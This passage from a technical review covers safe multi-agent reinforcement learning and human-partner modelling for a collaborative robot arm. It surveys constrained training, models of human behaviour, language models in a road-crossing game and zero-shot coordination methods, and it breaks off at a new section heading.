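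Evidence about individual partners also takes many shifts to collect. To show with 95% confidence that one person's chance of a collision is below 0.05 per shift, the arm would need 59 consecutive shifts with her without a collision, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Worst-case limits also weaken the Lagrangian method. For the arm, a range of partners is a range of environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a single-agent example in which the best Lagrange multiplier leads to the wrong answer when the method guards against a range of possible environments. The error disappears when the range shrinks to one environment.

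*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding a policy that satisfies a limit, with a stated confidence, when the teammate is unfamiliar. The method starts with recorded episodes, a set of candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. It uses part of the recordings to infer the teammate's type and how the environment behaves, and the rest to calculate, for each candidate, a cautious bound on the quantity being limited. It then selects the candidate with the highest estimated return among those whose bounds satisfy the limit, or reports "No Solution" if there are none. This option is valuable because ordinary training always produces a policy, whether or not it is safe.

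In a simple coordination game, a version that skipped the check chose a policy that broke the limit 10% to 25% of the time, while the checked version never did. In two larger games, the method needed about 5,000 recorded episodes before it regularly returned a policy. Its guarantee applies only if the teammate neither reacts to the agent's new policy nor changes after the recordings. People do both. In the Overcooked experiment, for example, they learned to step around the agent. Zorzi and colleagues ran no human trials, and their limits were on agreement between players or on reward, not on injury.

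No list of partners covers everyone who may walk up to the bench. Protecting a person who isn't on the list requires a check on each of the arm's actions, such as a safety filter.

### What constrained teams achieve

Patel and Truong designed Co2PO on the premise that many accidents in teams come from poor coordination, and that a Lagrangian penalty responds only after the harm. Each agent uses its own observations to estimate how likely it is to incur a safety cost within the next few steps. If the estimate passes a threshold, the agent posts the estimate to a shared blackboard, along with a summary of its state, a learned vector of its intent, and a yielding signal. Before acting, the other agents each read up to three messages, chosen by how similar the senders' states are to their own. Training uses the Lagrangian objective, fits the hazard estimate to the costs that followed, and adds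 a small penalty for writing to keep messages rare.

They tested it on seven simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, three million training steps and three random seeds. No human or human proxy took part. The comparison included MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent methods without a safety limit, and MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two constrained methods from *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). In the table, feasible return is the best average return at any checkpoint whose average cost was within budget. The figures cover the four tasks where the cost comes from moving too fast.

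| Method | Mean feasible return | Mean final cost | Highest peak cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 866 | 525.3 | 826 |
| HAPPO | 1023 | 536.1 | 838 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 27 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1593 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Co2PO | 1709 | 12.3 | 154 |

Co2PO earned 7% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian and finished within budget, but its cost was eight times as high. The methods also started with different penalty weights (0.1 for Co2PO and 0.78 for MAPPO-Lagrangian), which could account for some of the difference. The blackboard does seem to help. Without it, Co2PO's feasible return fell from 2054 to 1907 on one task and from 1468 to 1365 on another, close to MAPPO-Lagrangian's return on each.

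The violations during training are a bigger concern. Patel and Truong describe them as early and temporary, a tradeoff for faster learning, and concede that they would be unacceptable in some real systems. They report a peak cost of 231 for the four tasks together but 126 to 154 for each task separately, and do not explain the difference. Even the lowest figure is five times the budget. "Early" is also a generous description, because Co2PO's "time-to-feasible" ranges from 1.6 to 2.8 million steps out of three million, compared with 16,000 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's evaluation episodes went over budget. That share probably covers all of training, because MAPPO's was only 71% on a task where its final average cost was 667.

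In these four tasks, the agents are parts of a single robot. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which documents the benchmark, describes a two-agent "Ant" in which one agent is the front legs and the other is the back legs. These agents have to coordinate, but they cannot run into a stranger. The other three tasks, in which agents navigate a shared space, are closer to the packing bench. In the easiest, every method finished with zero cost, and HAPPO, which has no safety limit, outscored Co2PO 13 to 10. In the two harder ones, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode.

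Other recent results with separate agents are similar. In the StarCraft battles, Shmueli and Shperberg found that no method met a limit of zero casualties within 100,000 interactions, and their own method met 5 of the 12 looser limits. Zheng and colleagues had three simulated robots push a package past an obstacle. With their method, the package reached its goal without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of trials, compared with 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 8.8% for MAPPO. With three obstacles, their method succeeded in 3.5% of trials. Neither experiment included a person.

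### When both actions were acceptable

The arm and the person are each allowed to enter the left bin, but they collide if both enter at once. The safety cost therefore depends on both actions together, and a limit on it does not determine which of them should have waited.

In training, equal blame can make matters worse. Zheng and colleagues describe robots pushing a load towards an obstacle, where one should push sideways while the others keep going. If all of them receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin over the episode. If zᵢ is the strength of robot i's influence at a given moment, its share of the blame is

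wᵢ = zᵢ / Σ zⱼ.

This measures the size of the influence but not its direction, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation. A robot that pushed hard away from the obstacle could get as much blame as one that pushed towards it.

Splitting the penalty for a collision between a robot arm and a person weakens the training signal, because training can change only the arm's behavior. If the calculation assigns the person 80% of the blame, the arm receives only 20% of the penalty. It is safer to give the arm the full penalty for any collision it could have prevented. A designer can check whether the arm could have prevented a collision by holding the person's action fixed in simulation and trying the arm's other permitted actions, such as waiting. This test is useful for training but does not settle who was at fault, since the person could have waited too.

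Dividing fault among people and organisations requires a rule written in advance. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a short problem statement from a research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that commanders will avoid autonomous systems, even capable ones, if they must still answer for behaviour they cannot trust. It calls for clear lines of responsibility, which it says current assurance methods, including the US military's system safety standard, do not provide. It also reports that no current method connects a requirement on the whole system to formal requirements on its software, particularly for human-machine teams.

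At the bench, the requirement on the whole system might be that the gripper never moves within 10 cm of a hand. Someone has to divide this requirement into duties. The arm must stop early enough to keep that distance even when a hand moves as fast as it is likely to, the employer must keep the sensors working, and the person has no duty beyond her normal work. After a collision, investigators can check which duty failed. If everyone met their duties and the collision still happened, the division was wrong, and whoever approved it is responsible.

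Another option is to let only one party act at a time. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, train a manager that assigns control to one team member, under risk limits separate from the members' own rewards. This prevents simultaneous reaches, but it also stops the person and the arm from packing in parallel. Giving the person permanent right of way lets both work at once, but if she rests her hand on the edge of the left bin, the arm could wait all morning. A requirement that only counts collisions would miss this delay, so the requirements also need a limit on late orders.

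## Building a model of the human partner

Checking a limit on expected harm requires an estimate of how the person at the bench will act. Before any trials with people, that estimate has to come from a model of her policy. A designer can use the model to simulate her during training or to predict her next move. If the model is wrong, the robot arm learns to be careful at the wrong moments.

Researchers mostly use four kinds of model, and these give different forecasts for the same packer:

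| Model of the person | What it needs | What it predicts | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | Recordings of people doing this task | She acts as recorded packers did in similar states | Its output is arbitrary in states missing from the recordings |
| Noisily rational chooser | The value of each action to her, and how reliably she picks the best one | Mostly good reaches, with unrelated slips | It misses errors that she repeats |
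| Person with a hidden reward | A list of things she might care about | Good choices for a goal of her own | Her goal may not be on the list |
| Person with limited attention and reaction time | Measurements of human delays and perception | Sensible actions that come late | People have other limits too |

### Clones and missing states

A cloned policy learns only from states that people reached in the recorded data. The data contain no examples of what a person would do in any other state, so the policy's action there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

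A clone's own mistakes also lead it into states that the recordings don't cover. Suppose that on 1% of its reaches it makes a choice no person would make. Over 100 reaches, the chance of at least one such choice is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. That choice may put the clone in an unrecorded state, where its error rate can be much higher than 1%. For example, a clone trained only on shifts without mistakes may drop a part and then seal the empty box, whereas a person would pick the part up.

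Discarding bad recordings can therefore make a clone worse. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, trained small networks to imitate people playing a simple road-crossing game. The network trained only on the smoothest crossings did worse than three others whose data included clumsier ones. Yang and colleagues suggest it never learned to recover once coordination broke down.

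A single clone also blends different people. One packer in ten reaches across the bench and so runs a far higher risk of a collision. A clone fitted to all ten packers reaches across occasionally in every simulated shift, so every shift carries the average risk of roughly 0.04. The designer could apply a worst-tenth limit of 0.05 to these shifts and find no violation, because the simulation leaves out the high-risk packer.

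There is some evidence that real clones are narrow in this way. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared games played by the 2019 Overcooked clones with games played by people. The clones' games covered only a small part of the range of human play.

One repair is to learn a family of clones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to compress each recorded game into a short vector z that represents the player's style, and a second network to predict the player's next action from z and the game so far. Each new value of z gives a different simulated player. In games with real people, replacing a single clone with this family during training raised the agent's score from 53.5 to 59.7 in one kitchen. In a harder kitchen the score fell from 85.3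 to 77.5, though the difference was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues had only a few dozen human recordings, and they note that with so little data these clones also drift easily into unfamiliar states.

### The noisily rational chooser

The second model needs no recordings of the task if the designer knows what the person is trying to achieve. Let Q(s, a) be the return she can expect if she takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards. The chance that she takes it is proportional to exp(βQ), so

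P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. It has worked well in tasks such as helping a person to reach an object when the robot doesn't know in advance which object she wants.

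Suppose she can reach into the free bin, which has a value of 1.0, or across the arm's path, which has a value of 0.5. The chance that she picks the worse action is

1 / (1 + exp(0.5β)),

which is 27% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 10. Over 200 reaches, that is about 54 reaches across the arm's path or about one.

Overestimating β can lead the arm to join a plan that is too dangerous for its human partner. The joint packing plan, worth 8 − 50p, beats working alone only if p, her chance of failing and being injured, is below 10%. If the failure is reaching across, an arm that assumes β = 10 estimates the plan's value at about 7.7 and joins in. If her true β is 2, the plan is worth about −5.5. The arm plans correctly given its model of her, so the error comes entirely from its value for β.

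β is easy to overestimate from a short trial. A packer with β = 2 has a 0.73 chance of making each reach without a slip, so she makes five in a row about 21% of the time. Five clean reaches are therefore weak evidence that she is reliable.

The formula also makes mistakes rarer as their consequences get worse, a problem that a better estimate of β does not fix. If reaching across leads to an injury, and its value is −42 instead of 0.5, then even at β = 2 the predicted chance is about exp(−86), which is effectively zero. This would be reasonable if the packer knew that the gripper was coming, but if she hasn't noticed it, she will reach across about as often as if it were harmless. Q therefore has to be the value of the action as she sees it, which is harder to find out than the value in the designer's reward function.

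β may also vary during a shift. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, observes that simple algorithms often overestimate human rationality in collaboration, and replaces the constant with a function β(s) of the state. For the packer, β(s) might be high when the bench is tidy and low when three late orders are waiting. The price is that the designer must now learn a whole function, and the states with the lowest β may be the ones with the least data.

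### Errors that repeat

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) illustrate the problem with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. On the fifth day the model still predicts route B with high confidence because, given her current location, it ignores her past choices.

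They moved the formula up a level, from actions to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The model assumes that a person has one policy, probably a fairly good one, and keeps to it. Each action she takes is then evidence about which policy it is, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities.

At the bench, suppose one packer in ten reaches across the arm 90% of the time and the others do so 5% of the time. Before seeing a new packer work, the arm should estimate the chance that she will reach across as 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. After she does it once, the probability that she is one of the frequent reachers rises to 67%, and the chance that she will reach across again rises to 62%. After she does it twice, the chance of another reach is 88%. A model that treats her reaches as unrelated would still predict 13.5%.

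There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state and a random vector and returns action probabilities, with each vector giving a different policy. Training rewarded each policy for high return and the set as a whole for variety. They then sampled thousands of games from these policies and trained another network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. The method used no recordings of human play, but it required knowing the reward the person was pursuing.

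The test used recordings of people playing in three of the Overcooked kitchens. Boltzmann rationality predicted their actions no better than random guessing. The new model came close to the accuracy of a clone trained on other people's recordings in the same kitchens, even though it adapted to less than three minutes of each player's behaviour. An agent trained with the new model as its partner also did better with a human proxy than one trained with Boltzmann-rational partners.

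Giving that agent a memory of its partner's past actions made little difference, which is odd because the method's main advantage is learning from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are simply harder to train. They also warn that the model may do badly with a person whose behavior is very far from optimal.

### People with goals of their own

If a packer keeps leaving the nearest part in its bin, the arm can soon rule out random error. With β = 2 and the same two action values, the probability of four independent errors in a row is about 0.5%. More repetition would not help the arm distinguish a bad habit from a good reason, such as a crack in the part.

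Yu and colleagues modelled the second possibility with a hidden reward. Both players share the game, but only the agent pursues the official score. The simulated person pursues a reward of her own,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ records whether some event has happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each weight w says how much she likes or dislikes it. Drawing the weights at random produces people with different tastes.

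The paper's main example is a kitchen with one order for onion soup and one for tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so partners trained on the official score cook only onions, and an agent trained with those partners learns to do the same. If a person starts a tomato soup, the agent adds onions to the pot and ruins it. Three such agents scored between 16 and 23 when paired with a script that always put tomatoes in the pot, while an agent trained with hidden-reward partners scored 278.

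Sixty volunteers, split among five kitchens, then played with the agents. The agents scored about the same in the two simplest kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the agent trained with hidden-reward partners put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled pot 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others, and it was the only one that ever added tomatoes to a person's tomato soup. It still made some of these errors, so training with partners who had different preferences did not always enable it to identify a particular person's preference.

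Yu and colleagues prove that any consistent human policy can be explained by some hidden reward. A model that can fit every behaviour rules nothing out, so all of its predictive power comes from the list of events, which someone who knows the task must write by hand. A list for the bench might include picking up parts and closing boxes but leave out cracks, and then no weights on those events would describe a packer who avoids cracked parts. The proof also does not cover people who adapt to the agent.

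### Cognitively constrained partners

In October 2026, Simmons, De Ath and Everson at the University of Exeter proposed a model that limits what simulated people can perceive and how fast they can act, without changing their goals. Their paper, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, argues that hand-made rewards build the designer's biases into the simulated people. Reaction times are also easier to measure than hidden preferences.

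Their task is a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must touch down gently on a pad. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. The simulated person works the side thrusters under these limits:

- A processing delay, with a mean of 80 to 110 milliseconds depending on the partner, before she can respond to what is on the screen.
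- A movement delay of around 70 milliseconds before her key press takes effect.
- A recovery period of 120 to 150 milliseconds after an action, during which she cannot start another.
- A minimum press of 80 milliseconds.
- Perception thresholds. She notices a change in speed only once it exceeds 7% to 11%, and a change in tilt only once it exceeds 4.5% to 8%. Smaller changes add up until they cross the threshold.

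The delays vary between actions, with occasional long ones to represent lapses of attention. The researchers drew different settings for each of 45 partners and trained each on the ordinary task reward, so it learned to play as well as its limits allowed.

Processing and movement together take a person 140 to 190 milliseconds, and a gripper moving at half a metre per second covers 7 to 9.5 cm in that time. A simulated partner without these delays would already have pulled its hand back, and a robot arm trained with it would learn to rely on reactions faster than a person's.

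To test whether the partners play like people, the researchers asked 20 colleagues and acquaintances who were new to the game to play ten solo rounds each. They compared 22 features of play, using a distance measure that is zero when two groups behave identically. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people, and ordinary agents without the limits were 7.41 away. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, with a 95% range of 0.57 to 3.03. The limits therefore brought the partners closer to people, but their play still differed measurably from human play.

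| Feature | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time with no control pressed | about 45% | 31% | about 45% |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. People took more than twice as long as the constrained partners to correct a tilt, and the limits made the agents slightly less humanlike on this measure. One possible reason is that the partners still receive the craft's exact turning rate. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the partners could use this rate to work out the angle that the thresholds are supposed to blur. The partners also varied less than people in how long they held the main engine, with a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds compared with 171.

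An agent trained with the constrained partners averaged 250.8 points across four groups of simulated partners, all new to it. Agents trained by three existing methods averaged 251.7, 244.4 and 227.7. The agent trained with constrained partners was the only one to score higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner (266.6) than with the kind it had trained with (203.4), but much of that difference arose because the constrained partners were the hardest group for every agent. When the agents were compared on the same unfamiliar partners, it did about as well as the best two of the others.

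The pilot measured people playing alone, so it provides no evidence that the constrained partners respond to a teammate as people do. These partners cannot see whether the main engine is firing, which a person could tell from the exhaust on the screen. The researchers had approval for a study in which 100 people would play with all four types of agent, but had not run it when they published.

### Shared expectations at a crossing

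These models describe one person's choices, whereas Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for regularities in how two people settle who goes first. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian's speed and the other a vehicle's, as both head for the same crossing point on straight paths at right angles. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for time spent speeding up or slowing down, and the first to cross gains 50. In a collision, the pedestrian's score becomes −150 and the vehicle's −100. Games lasted about six seconds on average.

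The 96 participants came in groups of three. In each round, two played each other while the third played a scripted opponent, and nobody knew which kind of opponent they had. This produced 3,456 games between people.

The researchers then tested five language models, chosen partly because they are lightweight. They picked 6,924 moments from the human games when a player had sped up, slowed down or deliberately held speed. A language model took over that player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movement continued. Given a plain description of the game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick raised the estimated collision risk above the human level without becoming more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite raised both the estimated risk and the likelihood of crossing first, while GPT-5.4-Mini lowered both.

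A network trained on the human games estimated these collision risks from the latest second of movement. The recorded player could not brake in response to the language model. Like a behavioral clone, the network may also be unreliable when the language model chooses speeds that no recorded player chose.

Asking the models to predict the other player's movement before acting made little difference to their choices. Prompting them to fear a collision more than they wanted to cross lowered the estimated risk but made them overcautious, and their chance of crossing first fell significantly below the human level. Llama chose to slow down at 57% of the selected moments, compared with a third for the people.

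By comparing the games with high and low joint scores, the researchers arrived at three principles:

- Outcome predictability: both players can tell early on who will go first. The measure is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the predicted chances of the pedestrian crossing first, the vehicle crossing first, and a collision. It is 1.58 when all three are equally likely and about 0.57 when one of them has a 90% chance and the others share the rest. Added up over a game, it generally stayed below 5.27 in the best ones.
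- Value alignment: one player pushes ahead and the other yields. The researchers used speed and distance to give each player an angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic). In good games the two angles added up to about 90°.
- Advantage awareness: the player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. From an even start, the vehicle goes first more often, which the researchers attribute to its smaller collision penalty.

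They added these principles to the prompt, along with running values for the entropy and the angles. In the replays, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama now had a lower estimated collision risk than people and were as likely as people to cross first.

Language models respond too slowly to play this game live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's choices under each prompt. Another 24 people played 72 games each against these networks, 18 per prompt. The network based on the three principles achieved almost four times the total score of the one based on the plain prompt, and 43% more than pairs of people had. The human players also scored highest with it, averaging 68 points.

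Its total was only 12% higher than that of the risk-averse network. The two percentages imply that the risk-averse network scored about 28% above pairs of people (1.43/1.12 = 1.28), so its caution lowered its total much less with live partners than the replays suggested. The scoring helps to explain this, because a collision brings the total to −250, while the best possible total without one is 150. A strategy that prevents collisions can therefore still score well even if it crosses second quite often.

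The researchers also trained two reinforcement learning agents, one on the task reward alone and one on the task reward plus terms for the principles. The estimated collision risk settled at about 0.15 for the first and 0.05 for the second, though neither agent played with people. The researchers credit the principles for the lower risk, but the second agent's reward also had twice the weight on collision risk (0.030 instead of 0.015), which could account for part of the difference.

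Applying advantage awareness to a machine requires care. Under the prompt, the vehicle could be more assertive because it would lose less in a collision. This may accurately describe how people play, and it raises the joint score, but at the bench the same rule would have the arm go first because the person is the one who would get hurt.

The task is also much simpler than interactions on a street or at a workbench. Nobody can swerve, both players know all the positions, speeds and payoffs, and there are no bystanders. Players can lose only points, and people may take risks with points that they would not take with a car. The thresholds of 5.27 and 90° come from this game and would have to be measured again in any other setting.

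### With or without human data

Recordings are expensive to collect, may raise privacy concerns, and often don't transfer to a new layout. They also contain few examples of the rare errors that matter most for safety. If a packer makes a dangerous slip once in 10,000 reaches, a set of 2,000 recorded reaches has an 82% chance of containing no such slip. A designer can generate as many slips as she likes with a delay model or a low β, but she has to guess how often they occur.

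In the best direct comparison, Liang and colleagues had 80 people play Overcooked with nine kinds of agent. In the simpler of two kitchens, the best existing method without human data scored 76.2, and an agent trained with a clone scored 53.5. In the harder kitchen, where players could make onion or tomato soup, the clone-trained agent scored higher, with 85.3 against 64.0. This is probably because the simulated partners didn't cover some of the many ways people approach the harder kitchen.

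Combining the two sources gave the highest scores in both kitchens, 91.1 and 93.1. The researchers first trained their family of simulated players on artificial games, then adjusted it with the human recordings and drew new players from the region where the human games lay. They claim gains of 60% and 43% over the strongest competitors, but the gains calculated from their reported scores are 20% and 9%, and the 9% gain is not statistically significant.

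Researchers who argue for doing without human data still rely on people at other points, which also weakens their case. Simmons and colleagues took their delays from laboratory experiments and needed a pilot study to discover that their partners corrected tilts too fast. Laidlaw and Dragan needed recordings to show that Boltzmann rationality was no better than guessing. A small set of recordings is probably more useful for this kind of checking than for training a clone, if the designer sets some people's recordings aside for it. A second clone is a poor substitute, since Liang and colleagues found that agents trained with one clone did well with another in ways that did not carry over to real people.

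Recordings also go out of date as people learn. In the same study, players' scores rose from round to round, and about half of them described themselves as Overcooked novices. A model fitted to practised packers will underestimate how often a new packer reaches the wrong way. The designer therefore needs recordings from first shifts as well as later ones. First-shift recordings take longer to collect because each packer has only one first shift.

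## Training the agent for partners it has not met

Even a carefully checked set of partner models will leave out some of the people who come to work at the bench. A designer can prepare the arm for them by training it with many different simulated partners. If P is the distribution from which training draws a partner's policy σ, the usual objective is to

maximise E_{σ∼P}[J(π, σ)],

the average return across partners. In self-play, P contains only a copy of the agent. Most other methods differ in how they build P, and the objective itself gives no assurance that P resembles real people.

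### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed the smallest change to self-play. Many conventions depend on interchangeable parts of a game, such as the five colours in Hanabi, and Other-Play makes those conventions useless during training:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as any reshuffling of the colours.
2. At the start of each episode, the training program picks one relabelling φ at random and applies it to everything the agent's copy observes and does.
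3. The agent learns from the shared return, as in self-play.

The objective becomes E_φ[J(π, φ(π))]. If the agent uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", its relabelled partner receives the right colour only one time in five, so the code is no longer useful. In the lever game, an agent that picks one of the nine levers worth 1 matches its relabelled copy with probability 1/9. The lever worth 0.9 stays the same under every relabelling because no other lever has the same value, so the agent learns to choose it.

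At the packing bench, the relabelling would swap left and right. If the arm always reaches left and its copy always reaches right, swapping the copy's bins makes the two arms collide in half the episodes. The arm does better by watching which bin the hand approaches and taking the other one.

This works only if the bench is symmetrical. If the right bin is easier for a right-handed person to reach, left and right are not interchangeable, and swapping them would keep the arm from learning her likely preference. Relabelling also does not help with conventions that don't come from a symmetry, such as whether the arm holds the carton open or packs alone.

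### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted partners that differed in skill as well as in convention. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each starting from a different random network, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: untrained, about half as good as it eventually becomes, and fully trained.
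3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with a partner drawn at random from the 96 in each episode.

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. The partially trained versions represent less skilled people and require no extra training, since the training runs already produce them.

The partly trained partners were also essential. In Overcooked, the agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with a human proxy, but only 4.7 when the researchers trained it with finished partners alone. When it played with partners that acted at random, its average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the size and memory of the training partners' networks as well made no real difference.

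In a trial with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, a population agent or a clone-trained agent (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047). The clone-trained agent was a weak competitor because the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of the data to train its clone.

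The ranking reversed in a later trial by Liang and colleagues. In both of their kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored more than twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play runs instead of 32, but this probably explains only a small part of the reversal. In tests by Strouse and colleagues, increasing the number of runs from eight to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 9.1 to 10.6, and increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

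### Populations built for diversity

Independent training runs may settle on the same few conventions, so some methods reward partners for being different from one another. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) gives the population of partners a bonus for varied actions. But two partners can move very differently and still divide the work with the agent in the same way.

Another approach, cross-play minimisation, counts partners as different only if they work badly together. A new partner σ trains to maximise

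J(σ, σ) − αJ(σ, σ′),

where σ′ is a partner already in the population and α sets how much incompatibility is worth. A partner can score well on this by cheating. It can detect that its teammate is a stranger and then ruin the task on purpose. An arm trained with such saboteurs might learn that it is best to work alone.

CoMeDi, a method of this kind, discourages sabotage with mixed play. The partner must cooperate with a copy of itself from situations it reached partly with someone else, so it can't safely treat those situations as a cue to misbehave. But the method also left out a legitimate preference in the harder kitchen, where players can cook onion or tomato soup. Liang and colleagues found that the CoMeDi agent never learned to use tomatoes. They explain that the method avoids including both an onion cook and a tomato cook because together they can spoil a pot beyond repair. People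 did want to cook tomatoes, and the agent scored 27.1 with human partners, compared with 64.0 for MEP.

Cross-play minimisation also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Generation Of Diverse Cooperative Agents With World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) points out that it trains every partner from scratch and needs several types of game for each, and proposes replacing much of this play with games generated by a learned simulator. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul) argues that a population of partners also needs specialists, which each commit to a particular way of playing.

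The number of partners needed grows quickly with the number of conventions. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested a game in which four agents must each go to a different one of four goals. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign them. If each training run settles on one of these at random, n runs cover an expected share of

1 − (23/24)ⁿ.

Eight training runs cover 29% of the conventions, 32 cover 74%, and 71 are needed to reach 95%. The Fictitious Co-Play agents in this game scored 987 when paired with copies of themselves but only 236 with partners from separate training runs.

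Kang and colleagues got much closer, with 982 and 957. Their method penalises a partner for approaching a few randomly chosen states, which forces it to find another way to do the task. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half with a copy of itself, and it never learns which states were penalised. As training goes on, the method chooses fewer states whose loss would badly damage the partner's performance. This makes training more efficient, but the agent spends less time with badly impaired partners, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

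### Partners from a generative model

A fixed population limits the agent to the partners the designer has trained. Liang and colleagues used the same two networks that model human players to generate an unlimited number of partners from a population. They had the simulated partners play 100,000 games with one another and trained the networks on the results. In each training episode of the main agent, they drew a new style vector z from a normal distribution, and the second network played as a partner with that style.

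The table shows average scores with people for agents trained directly with each population and for agents trained with a generative model of it.

| Population | Simpler kitchen: direct | Simpler kitchen: generative | Harder kitchen: direct | Harder kitchen: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |

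All six gains except MEP's in the simpler kitchen are statistically significant. The CoMeDi row shows that the approach is limited by the population it learns from. CoMeDi's population never used tomatoes, so the generative model had no tomato games to learn from, and the new agent failed in the same way as the old one.

Adding human recordings can also hurt performance badly. In an earlier trial, adjusting both networks with human games gave the best score in the simpler kitchen, 91.8, but only 34.1 in the harder one, where adjusting just the second network scored 103.8. Liang and colleagues had 11 human games for training in the harder kitchen and suspect that the model fitted them too closely. Stronger regularisation later fixed this in simulation.

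### Cross-environment training

All of these partners share one kitchen. An agent may learn to walk three squares left and press a key, which works until someone moves the pot. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept self-play and varied the kitchen instead of the partner:

maximise E_{m∼M}[J(π, π; m)],

where each m is a different layout.

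They first tried this in a small grid game, in which two players must step onto different goal squares. Fixed layouts let self-play agents rely on rules such as "I go up, you go down". Such rules stop working when the players and goals start in new places every episode. Agents trained this way earned a normalised score of 0.93 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 of a player that always responds perfectly. The benefit shrank when the researchers added a second pair of valid goals, where the agents scored 0.40 compared with 0.25 for Fictitious Co-Play.

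The generator for Overcooked can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Each agent trained for three billion steps, which takes about five hours at the generator's top speed on one graphics processor. The cross-environment agents could play in 100 newly generated kitchens, but the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero in all of them. Agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions, also scored zero in all 100.

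Those kitchens were only partly new, though, because the generator takes its walls from the five standard Overcooked layouts and moves the pots, ingredients and serving points around. For the packing arm, this is like moving the bins around one of five familiar benches, which gives little evidence of how the arm would perform in an unfamiliar building.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in two of the standard layouts. The cross-environment agent scored higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent (p < .001), although it had never trained on these exact layouts and the Fictitious Co-Play agent had. It scored lower than E3T, but people rated it the easiest to coordinate with and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often on average.

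Of the measures used in these trials, the collision count comes closest to measuring physical safety. The highest-scoring agent did not have the fewest collisions, so choosing an agent by score would have meant accepting more of them. Jha and colleagues suspect that staying out of the way is a general norm, useful in every kitchen, and that agents learn it by training on varied layouts. In Overcooked, the ordinary reward already discourages collisions because they waste time, but the same kind of reward would not discourage a robot arm from pushing a person's hand aside if doing so saved time.

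The researchers also tried varying the partners. When they combined varied kitchens with E3T's noisy partners, cross-play scores on the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute the drop to the extra noise and suggest that larger networks and longer training might help.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

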